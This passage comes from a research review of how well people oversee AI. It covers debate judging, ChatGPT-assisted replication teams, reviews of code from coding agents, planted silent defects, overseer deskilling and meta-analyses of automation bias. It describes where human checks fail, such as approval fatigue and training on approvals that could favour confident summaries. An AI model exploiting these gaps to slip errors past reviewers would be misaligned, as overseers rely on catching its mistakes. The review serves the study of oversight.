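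Carro and colleagues also ran new experiments with 507 people, who acted as judges on little-known scientific and technological developments. For example, a judge had to decide whether US policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. Judges picked a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. In a comparison group, judges could question a single copy, which argued for the wrong statement half the time.

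| Judges who were right | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The improvement with debate was statistically significant. Some of it may come from random changes of mind, which raise accuracy when most people start out wrong. The percentages imply that there were 92 judges and that 15 more of them were right after the debate than before. If 40% of them had switched at random, we would expect about six more right answers, so random switching probably explains only part of the gain. The comparison with the single adviser is weaker, because the final scores differ by about 9 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 15.

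Combining several judges' answers improved accuracy further. When Carro and colleagues gave more weight to confident judges, the groups were right 65.3% of the time after the debate, compared with 45.8% before it. Letting judges discuss the debate did not improve accuracy. Confident judges were also more likely to be right. About 28% of judges rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 after a debate, and 75% of them were right.

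*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found that judges did better with debate than with a single adviser. Human judges reached 70.1% accuracy, and language models instructed to judge as particular kinds of people were more accurate.

Other evidence is less favourable to debate. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, people given a one-round debate were no more accurate than people given no help. Recchia and colleagues found that arguments for both answers helped people when GPT-3.5 was wrong, but people who read them gave less accurate final probabilities than people who didn't. The experiments also differ in how often the AI was wrong. Carro's single adviser was wrong half the time, while GPT-3.5 was wrong on a quarter of the questions. Debate compares better with a single adviser when that adviser is often wrong.

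Developers could also let a weaker AI judge the debates. When Carro and colleagues tried this, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be due to chance. Both models were far more accurate before reading any debate than the human judges were afterwards, so on these questions a developer would do better to ask GPT-5.2 directly than to have people judge debates. Supporters of debate intend it for harder questions, where no trusted judge knows the answer. Researchers can't easily test it on those because they need the right answers to score the judges.

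## Research teams and software developers: longer work with AI

The raters of AI safety tasks judged one short item at a time. Much professional work takes hours or weeks and passes between several people, so they also have to decide what to check, who will check it and when to stop.

In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 288 researchers, from master's students to professors, to 103 teams of about three. Each team had seven hours to reproduce the numbers in a published social science paper by rerunning its original code, look for errors in the code and data, and propose two further tests of the findings.

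Some teams worked without AI, some could use ChatGPT however they liked, and the rest had to let ChatGPT lead. Teams in the last group couldn't read the paper or look at its code and data themselves, and had to pass everything through ChatGPT. The events took place between February and November 2024, with GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

| Average per team | No AI (33 teams) | ChatGPT helping (35 teams) | ChatGPT leading (35 teams) |
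|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the published results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Minutes needed to reproduce them | 82 | 93 | 180 |
| Minor errors found | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Major errors found | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |

Teams with help from ChatGPT found fewer than half as many major errors (those that could affect the paper's claims) as teams without AI. The difference in minor errors could easily be due to chance. ChatGPT gave no measurable advantage on any other task.

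The papers' authors made the errors in this experiment, so it tests whether AI helps people check human work, not whether people correct the AI. The result for major errors is less certain than the averages suggest. After adjusting for team make-up and event, Brodeur and colleagues estimate that teams with ChatGPT's help found 1.02 fewer major errors than teams without AI, with an interval from 0.30 to 1.74. But the number found varied greatly among the teams without AI, and those who used the statistics program Stata found far more than the others, so a few very successful teams may account for much of the gap. The share of known errors that teams missed did not differ significantly between the two groups.

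The average team missed about 85% of the known errors. Rough estimates from the regression results are 78% for teams without AI, 82% for teams that ChatGPT helped and 93% for teams that it led. Teams in the three groups reported similar numbers of false errors, so those led by ChatGPT seem to have been worse at recognising errors rather than more reluctant to report them.

These researchers' poor results don't show what happens when experts supervise a capable AI. The rules barred them from using the kind of outside information that helped the Allegheny call screeners, so they had little to check ChatGPT against. The models are also old, and Brodeur and colleagues describe the 37% as a lower bound on what AI could do.

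They suggest that an automated first attempt could still be useful, since reproducing one economics paper costs about $365 on average. But a journal would have to interpret the outcome carefully. The organisers had reproduced every selected result before the events, so each failure was a false alarm. A journal that treated failure as a sign of a faulty paper would have wrongly suspected the paper 63% of the time. It could more safely have used the successes to decide which papers needed no further attempt.

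### Who checks what

Studies of single decisions leave out how team members can let an error through together. *AI-teaming* (Schmutz, Outland and colleagues, 2024) reviews research on these problems. One of its main concepts is the shared mental model, the knowledge team members share that lets them anticipate what the others will do. In a team that checks code, this includes knowing who has checked which part.

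In a hypothetical project, two reviewers each have time to check half of the files, and each finds 80% of the errors in the files she checks.

| How they divide the files | Errors found |
|---|---|
| They agree on separate halves | 80% |
| Each picks files at random | 64% |
| Both check the same half | 48% |

The reviewers are equally skilled and work equally hard in all three cases. An AI assistant can make the worst case more likely if both reviewers look only at the parts it mentions and assume it has dealt with the rest.

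People also have to tell one another what they know. Schmutz and colleagues describe experiments by Demir and colleagues in which three-person teams operated drones. Teams with an AI member performed worse than all-human teams and were less likely to ask for information or to offer it unasked. In a video game studied by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, replacing a person with an AI led to more coordination failures, and the remaining people made less effort.

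Some of this may come from what people believe about their teammate. In a study by Musick and colleagues, participants who thought they were working with an AI said it was harder to develop a shared understanding, but their "AI" teammates were people. As with the Greek teachers, the label alone seems to have changed how people responded. The evidence that a poor shared understanding causes poor results is weaker. Schmutz and colleagues found no study that measured this link in teams with an AI, and note that the "teammate" in many experiments was closer to a tool.

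The AI's autonomy affects how a team should divide the checking. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming*, distinguish role specification (giving each member defined tasks) from role fluidity (letting members exchange tasks as conditions change). An AI that only answers questions leaves the roles to the people, but one that plans and carries out work can change who does what without anyone having decided it. Lou and colleagues add that an AI can't bear full responsibility for a decision, so a person may have to answer for work that nobody on the team took on.

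### Overseeing agents

An AI agent is a system that plans a task and carries out many steps, such as searching files, editing code and running tests. Small error rates add up over many steps. If each of 50 steps has a 1% chance of introducing an error, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error is about 39%. If an overseer catches half of the errors, the chance of an error remaining from any one step falls to only 0.5%, but about 22% of jobs still contain at least one.

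For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they supervise software agents. The developers set limits beforehand, planned the task with the agent, watched it as it ran and reviewed the result. They found agent-written code hard to review and used shortcuts, such as treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, so other workplaces may differ. Interviews also can't show how many errors the shortcuts let through.

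Field data can show how reviewing changes when agents produce much more work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of proposed changes to a program, which colleagues can review before someone merges it into the main code.

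The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. AI may not have caused all of that increase. The main estimate by He and colleagues, which compares each developer with coworkers in the same month, is a factor of about 1.5. The typical pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the developers didn't raise the count by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

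| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

These percentages don't reflect the growth in the company's total number of pull requests, which rose by a factor of 3.1. By a rough calculation, the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold, and reviewers commented on about two thirds more pull requests than before but couldn't keep up with the volume.

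Reviewers don't seem to have given AI-written code less attention. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and found that those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as others to receive a human review. After the goal was set, the AI-labelled pull requests also received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merging.

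Data from other organisations are mixed. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), an analysis of 224 organisations, colleagues reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traces of AI. The median rate for those with such traces was 8.1 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. The difference may have more to do with which developers use AI than with how colleagues treat its code. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that agents' pull requests merged faster than human ones, although those from four of the five agents drew more comments. The agents' requests may have merged faster because people gave the agents smaller and better-defined jobs.

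### What stable merge and revert rates can hide

The company's merge rate fell slightly, from 91% to 85%, while its rate of reverts (changes that undo earlier ones) stayed flat or declined a little. These figures suggest there was no sudden, obvious damage, but they are weak evidence of how well people review code.

If one pull request in ten has a serious defect, reviewers who reject 60% of the defective ones and 3% of the sound ones will merge about 91% of all pull requests. Reviewers who can't recognise defects and reject 9% at random will merge the same share. To tell the two groups apart, the company would need to know which pull requests were defective.

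Reverts are better evidence because they come after the merge, but they happen only when somebody discovers the problem and chooses to undo the change rather than repair it. Developers may discover fewer problems if fewer of them have read the code. He and colleagues also estimate that bug fixes per developer rose by a factor of 2.6, compared with 1.8 for pull requests overall. They couldn't tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old defects or with new ones in AI-written code. After merging AI-written code, however, authors were no more likely to submit a bug fix to the same project within two weeks than to submit a new feature.

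He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but acknowledge that their measures miss defects, outages and code that will be hard to maintain. The company was also unusually keen on AI and did not limit spending on it, so other firms may see smaller gains in output.

### Code that looks fine

Researchers have to plant errors in an agent's work to measure how well people catch them. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 12 regular AI users about times they had accepted its work without checking it carefully. Some had done so deliberately because the task was unimportant or they were in a hurry. Others realised only afterwards that they hadn't checked carefully. One said they had checked a system at first, then decided to "offload this" once it was doing well. Several said they checked only whether the final result worked.

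The researchers then had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's first attempt was correct in two tasks. In two others, it contained a defect that made the supplied tests fail, and in the last two, a defect that the tests didn't catch. The researchers told participants in the instructions that passing the tests did not guarantee correct code.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a known result (39%). In 79% of the cases where they did not fix the defect, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

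| What participants did with the silent defects | Cases, of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked anything beyond the supplied tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed the other two without going through all of these steps. In 34 of the 43 failures, the participant never produced evidence of the defect. In five she misread the evidence, and in four she failed to repair the defect. Most were therefore failures of noticing, even though nearly everyone did some checking.

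In one task, the agent had to calculate what a member owed, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should be zero. Running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its work might not. A person would think of the refund test only by asking what could be wrong with this particular program.

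People who rated themselves as more skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39%, and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no significant difference. These percentages are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but they fit the idea that people need to be able to do a task to check it.

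Visible failures may also make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with failed tests, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people. If the pattern is real, people overseeing a reliable agent would be at their least careful most of the time, much like the participants in the flight simulator whose automated routine behaved predictably.

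People fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first three tasks. After the researchers showed them how their earlier solutions had performed, they fixed 51% in the last three, and their confidence hardly changed. The improvement may be due to the feedback, practice or both.

The experiment was controlled, but each task involved a single function, and the researchers had prepared the agent's first attempts. Two thirds of those attempts were wrong, far more than most developers would tolerate. The experiment can't show how people supervise an agent that works for hours and usually succeeds.

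### Does overseeing wear away the skill it needs?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the problem gets worse with time and that "oversight degrades the overseer". It is a position paper that reviews other people's evidence and reports no new measurements.

People who approve one request after another get tired and stop reading closely, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue. People who leave the work to an agent get less practice at it, as Bainbridge's plant operators did, and may forget how to recognise a mistake. A break can restore attention but not a forgotten skill, so the two problems need different remedies.

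Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers may use people's approvals to train the next version of an agent. If tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour confident summaries that discourage closer inspection. Raters already approved more unsafe robot plans when they had AI help, but experiments are needed to test whether training on such approvals makes agents harder to oversee.

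They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent acts and asks for permission. This difference is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it doesn't show that adaptation will fail. Much of their evidence for mental decline consists of developers' own reports and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model, neither of which measures how many errors people catch.

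More direct evidence of lost skill comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. The margin of error on this fall of six percentage points is about 4.5 points either way.

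The doctors may have lost some skill, or they may have searched less carefully because they were used to the AI pointing things out. Other explanations are possible because the study was observational. The two periods involved different patients, and the centres' workload or staffing could have changed at the same time. Researchers would need a comparison group of doctors who never used the AI to separate its effect from those changes.

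Even a real loss of this kind doesn't mean that the AI is harmful overall. Suppose that a clinic uses AI for a share s of its examinations, that it raises detection by g percentage points there, and that detection falls by six points in the rest. The clinic finds more growths overall if

s × g > (1 − s) × 6

If g is also six, the clinic gains as long as it uses the AI for more than half of its examinations. The loss matters most where the AI is often unavailable, or where doctors need the same skill to notice what the AI misses.

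*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which 52 mostly junior programmers learned an unfamiliar Python library, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz soon afterwards, the AI group averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the others. The gap was largest on questions about finding and fixing errors, the ability an overseer needs most. However, the experiment tested how well people learn a new skill, not whether they lose one they already have, and about an hour of learning can't show what happens over a career.

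None of these studies tests the central claim that supervising agents for months makes people worse at correcting them. The study by He and colleagues followed developers for over two years but couldn't measure the errors that reviewers missed. Dissanayake and colleagues measured missed errors, but only within one session. Budzyń and colleagues measured detection without AI help, not how well people corrected a machine.

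Mitchell and colleagues suggest that employers plant known errors in an agent's output and check whether overseers catch them, which could supply the missing measurement. They warn that managers could misuse the results to monitor staff, and a company would also have to remove every planted error. A trial could randomly assign some developers to supervise agents all week and others to spend one day a week writing code without AI. After six months, both groups would review the same mixture of sound and defective code.

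Such a trial would need about 350 planted defects in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between correction rates of 40% and 30%. With ten defects per person, each group would need at least 35 developers, and probably more, because some people catch far more errors than others.

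## What pooled studies show

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments statistically, which gives a more precise average and can show where results differ. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) included only experiments that reported how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well the two did together. A search of three databases for work published between January 2020 and June 2023 returned 5,126 papers, and 74 qualified. These described 106 experiments, which produced 370 results because many tested several conditions.

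To compare results from different tasks, the researchers converted each one into Hedges' g, which is roughly

g = (team's average score − comparison's average score) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. If it is 10 percentage points, a g of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points.

On average, teams of people and AI did better than people working alone (g = 0.64, 95% interval 0.53 to 0.74). If scores follow a normal curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. But teams did worse than whichever of the human or the AI did better alone (g = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07), so on average it would have been slightly better to leave the task to the stronger partner. The first figure may be too high, because there were signs that journals favoured studies in which AI helped people. The researchers found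 no such signs for the second figure.

The averages also combine very different results. The researchers estimate that about 98% of the variation in the second comparison came from something other than sampling error, so −0.23 is a poor forecast for any particular workplace.

### Which partner was better alone

The effect varied most with whether people or the AI did better alone. When people were better, the team did better than either did alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

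Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one experiment that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks.

| Right answers | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. Part of the contrast would arise even if people judged advice equally well in both tasks. Suppose that in both, when the AI disagrees with them, people switch to its answer a third of the time if it is right and a fifth of the time if it is wrong, and that their errors are unrelated to the AI's. They would get roughly 63% of the hotel reviews and 81% of the birds right. The hotel result is 10 points below what the more accurate of the two, person or AI, would score alone, while the bird result matches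 it. But this doesn't explain the 90% on birds, so people probably did judge the advice better when they knew more about birds.

The type of task also mattered. Teams showed a performance loss when they chose among fixed options (g = −0.27) and a possible gain when they created something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19). The gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two types of task was significant. Explanations, confidence scores and the type of participant made no significant difference.

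In over 95% of cases, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Only three experiments assigned the human and the AI separate parts of the task in advance, too few to show whether that works better.

### The same pattern with generative AI

Most of the systems in the 2024 analysis were not generative. The same researchers have since published an update on generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). The update draws on an almost entirely different set of studies.

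| | 2024 analysis | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Team compared with people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Team compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The intervals in the last row overlap, so the update doesn't show that teams have got worse relative to their stronger partner. The −0.35 estimate shrinks to −0.20 without the outlying experiments. It is also based on only 171 of the update's 1,955 results, because most experiments with generative AI didn't measure how well the AI did alone.

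In the update, teams did better when the human and the AI handled different parts of the work. Compared with working alone, people also gained more from AI help when it came with explanations. As in the fact-checking experiments, the explanations may simply have made people more likely to agree with a more accurate AI. Both findings are tentative because the researchers tested many features without correcting for multiple comparisons.

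AI agents searched for the papers, selected them and extracted the numbers. A second agent, built on another developer's model, rechecked the numbers from 30 papers and found no errors. Even if that agent missed nothing, a sample of 30 is small enough that about one paper in ten could still contain mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues call for larger independent audits.

### Why accuracy doesn't reveal the correction rate

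A team's accuracy depends not only on how many of the AI's errors people correct, but also on how often the AI errs and how many of its right answers people spoil. If the AI is right 90% of the time, an overseer who corrects 70% of its errors and spoils 10% of its right answers reaches 88% accuracy. An overseer who corrects none of the errors and spoils about 2% of the right answers reaches the same accuracy, so readers can't distinguish the two from a meta-analysis of accuracy.

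*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a pooled correction rate by reanalysing more than 41,000 judgements from ten datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis, deepfake detection and predictions of rearrest. The AI was right 77% of the time. When it contradicted someone's first answer, people switched to its answer 34% of the time if it was right, and kept their own 80% of the time if it was wrong.

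That 80% leaves out the cases where the person started with the same wrong answer as the AI, so it is not the correction rate. The table shows estimated outcomes for 100 cases, assuming there are two possible answers and people keep their answer when the AI agrees with it.

| AI's answer | Person's first answer | Cases | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 56 | 56 |
| Right | Wrong | 21 | 7 |
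| Wrong | Right | 13 | 10 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 |

People corrected about 45% of the AI's errors and overrode about 18% of its right answers. With advice, they got about 74% right. They would have got 69% right alone, and the AI alone got 77% right. In both meta-analyses, the team's performance fell between that of the people and the AI. The 45% is approximate because the percentages come from statistical models and don't fit together exactly.

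*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar rate from a single experiment in which the AI was wrong a quarter of the time. Its figures imply that people overrode 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the right advice. Richer interfaces made people agree with the AI more often but did not make them better at telling when it was wrong.

A procedure can improve overall accuracy while correcting fewer of the AI's errors. Berger and colleagues used the existing judgements to calculate what would happen if a person and the AI each judged a case independently, and a second person broke any tie. This procedure was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 percentage points on average. But it was about 12 points less accurate on the cases the AI got wrong. The second person let through more of the AI's errors but made better use of its right answers,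 which were far more common. A hospital that cares most about a few dangerous errors might reasonably prefer giving people advice, despite the lower overall accuracy. The tiebreaker also adds work, since people and the AI disagreed on 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

### Reviews of automation bias

Some reviews examine whether people follow wrong advice. An early review by Goddard and colleagues (2012) covered computer aids that predate current AI. According to *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), the 2012 review concluded that experience and confidence in one's own decision reduce over-reliance, while workload, complex tasks and time pressure increase it. It identified a general disposition to trust as the strongest influence. Lyell and Coiera (2017) put more weight on how hard the machine's output is to verify, and found that automation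 bias also occurs when people have only one task.

Romeo and Conti's review covers 35 studies from 2015 to 2025, with 19,774 participants. The studies most often measured agreement with incorrect AI recommendations, which this report calls undercorrection. The review compares the studies in words and gives no average rate. Romeo and Conti judge professional experience to be the most important protection, though an incomplete one. In a study by Bond and colleagues, wrong automated readings of heart traces reduced accuracy from about 85% to 42% among cardiology fellows, and from 86% to 27% among other physicians.

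Romeo and Conti also qualify some of Goddard's conclusions. They found that confidence doesn't protect inexperienced clinicians, and that trust in the particular situation may matter more than a general tendency to trust. They also found no evidence that holding people accountable helps. In a hiring experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, people checked more thoroughly after learning that the AI could make mistakes, but not after being reminded of their responsibility.

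Three of the studies found no automation bias. In one, people making decisions about teachers' jobs followed an algorithm's low scores more readily when the scores matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic background. The three studies suggest that people mainly accept advice that agrees with what they already think. If so, an overseer is least likely to correct the errors she would have made herself. These are the ten cases in the last row of the table above.

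The review included only experiments on automation bias or over-reliance. Researchers who study a bias usually choose tasks likely to produce it, so the review may overstate how common the bias is.

### Crowdworkers and professionals

Many participants in these experiments are crowdworkers, who do short online tasks for small payments and may check less carefully than people whose jobs depend on the result. Ziadeh and Knoche counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not, then looked at who had taken part.

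Five of the studies that found automation bias used crowdworkers on tasks they had no stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two recruited people with relevant knowledge but gave them tasks unlike their work. Three tested experts on their own kind of task and found much weaker evidence of bias. These counts add up to ten, but only nine studies found the bias, so the sorting isn't exact. All four studies that did not find automation bias tested experts on tasks that fitted their jobs.

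This supports the suspicion that studies of crowdworkers exaggerate the problem, but a count of studies is a crude measure because it gives a small study the same weight as a large one, and a small study of experts can easily miss a real effect. One of the four is the study of Allegheny's call screeners, who had the caller's account and the family's records as well as experience. Many of the studies that found bias also asked people to predict the future, which is hard for anyone. Mammography was the daily work of the most experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study, yet they chose the right category less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

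Giving both groups the same task is more informative. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and online participants judged tutoring decisions with an AI's help. When the AI's label was wrong, the tutors seem to have been wrong 66% of the time and the online participants 76%. The difference was significant, but it disappeared when the AI also gave its reasoning. Studies using crowdworkers may therefore overstate undercorrection among professionals by about ten percentage points, but professionals still often fail to correct the AI.

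Few experiments can establish when people correct AI errors and when they accept them. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people relied on AI when they should, and 20 of those studies recruited novices.

### From experiments to working conditions

Most of these estimates come from experiments in which the AI is wrong far more often than a system an organisation would choose to keep. It was wrong on 23% of cases in Berger's datasets and 30% of Dratsch's test mammograms. Because people object less readily when errors are rare, these experiments probably overstate how often people correct AI errors at work. They also make overcorrection look less harmful. If the rates estimated from Berger's data stayed the same, people would score about 3 points below an AI that is right 77% of the time, but 15 points below one that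 is right 95% of the time.

Planted errors can also differ in kind from natural ones, which could bias the estimates in either direction. A blunder that no real system would make is easy to catch, but the errors in the film questions and the bat-and-ball problem were chosen to be hard to recognise.

Most experiments last a single session. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues, in response to the 2024 meta-analysis, that such designs keep people from learning how to work with the AI. If workers regularly find out which outputs were wrong, short experiments probably understate how many errors they will eventually catch. If they rarely find out, months of mostly correct outputs could make them check less, and short experiments would overstate how many errors they will catch. The second case is probably more common, since missed errors often stay hidden.

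The estimates probably overstate how well people oversee AI, because the studies used older models. As discussed for fact-checkers, a better model leaves fewer errors that people can recognise. Results from experiments in which the AI outperformed the person suggest that teams will fall further behind the AI alone as models improve. Sánchez suggests that fluent language may also make wrong answers more convincing, but found no study that tested this directly.

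By contrast, low stakes may lead experiments to understate how much people check AI output when errors matter, because participants who lose nothing by accepting an error have little reason to look for it. Marcoccia and colleagues found that people relied on the AI less and overrode it more when they were paid for accuracy. The understatement is probably modest, because most of those people still followed wrong advice, and real jobs bring queues and deadlines along with higher stakes. Romeo and Conti conclude that risk has no clear effect on automation bias.

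Finally, researchers don't agree on what to count. Raees and Papangelis found three competing views of appropriate reliance in their 22 studies. The studies tabulated in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) differed in whether they measured disagreement with the AI, acceptance of its errors, follow-up questions or the accuracy of the final decision. The choice of measure can change the result considerably. In Berger's data, people gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one 20% of the time, but by the rough calculation above, they left about 55% of all the AI's errors in place. The 20% figure better measures how far the AI misled them, but it understates how many errors an organisation should expect to get past its reviewers.
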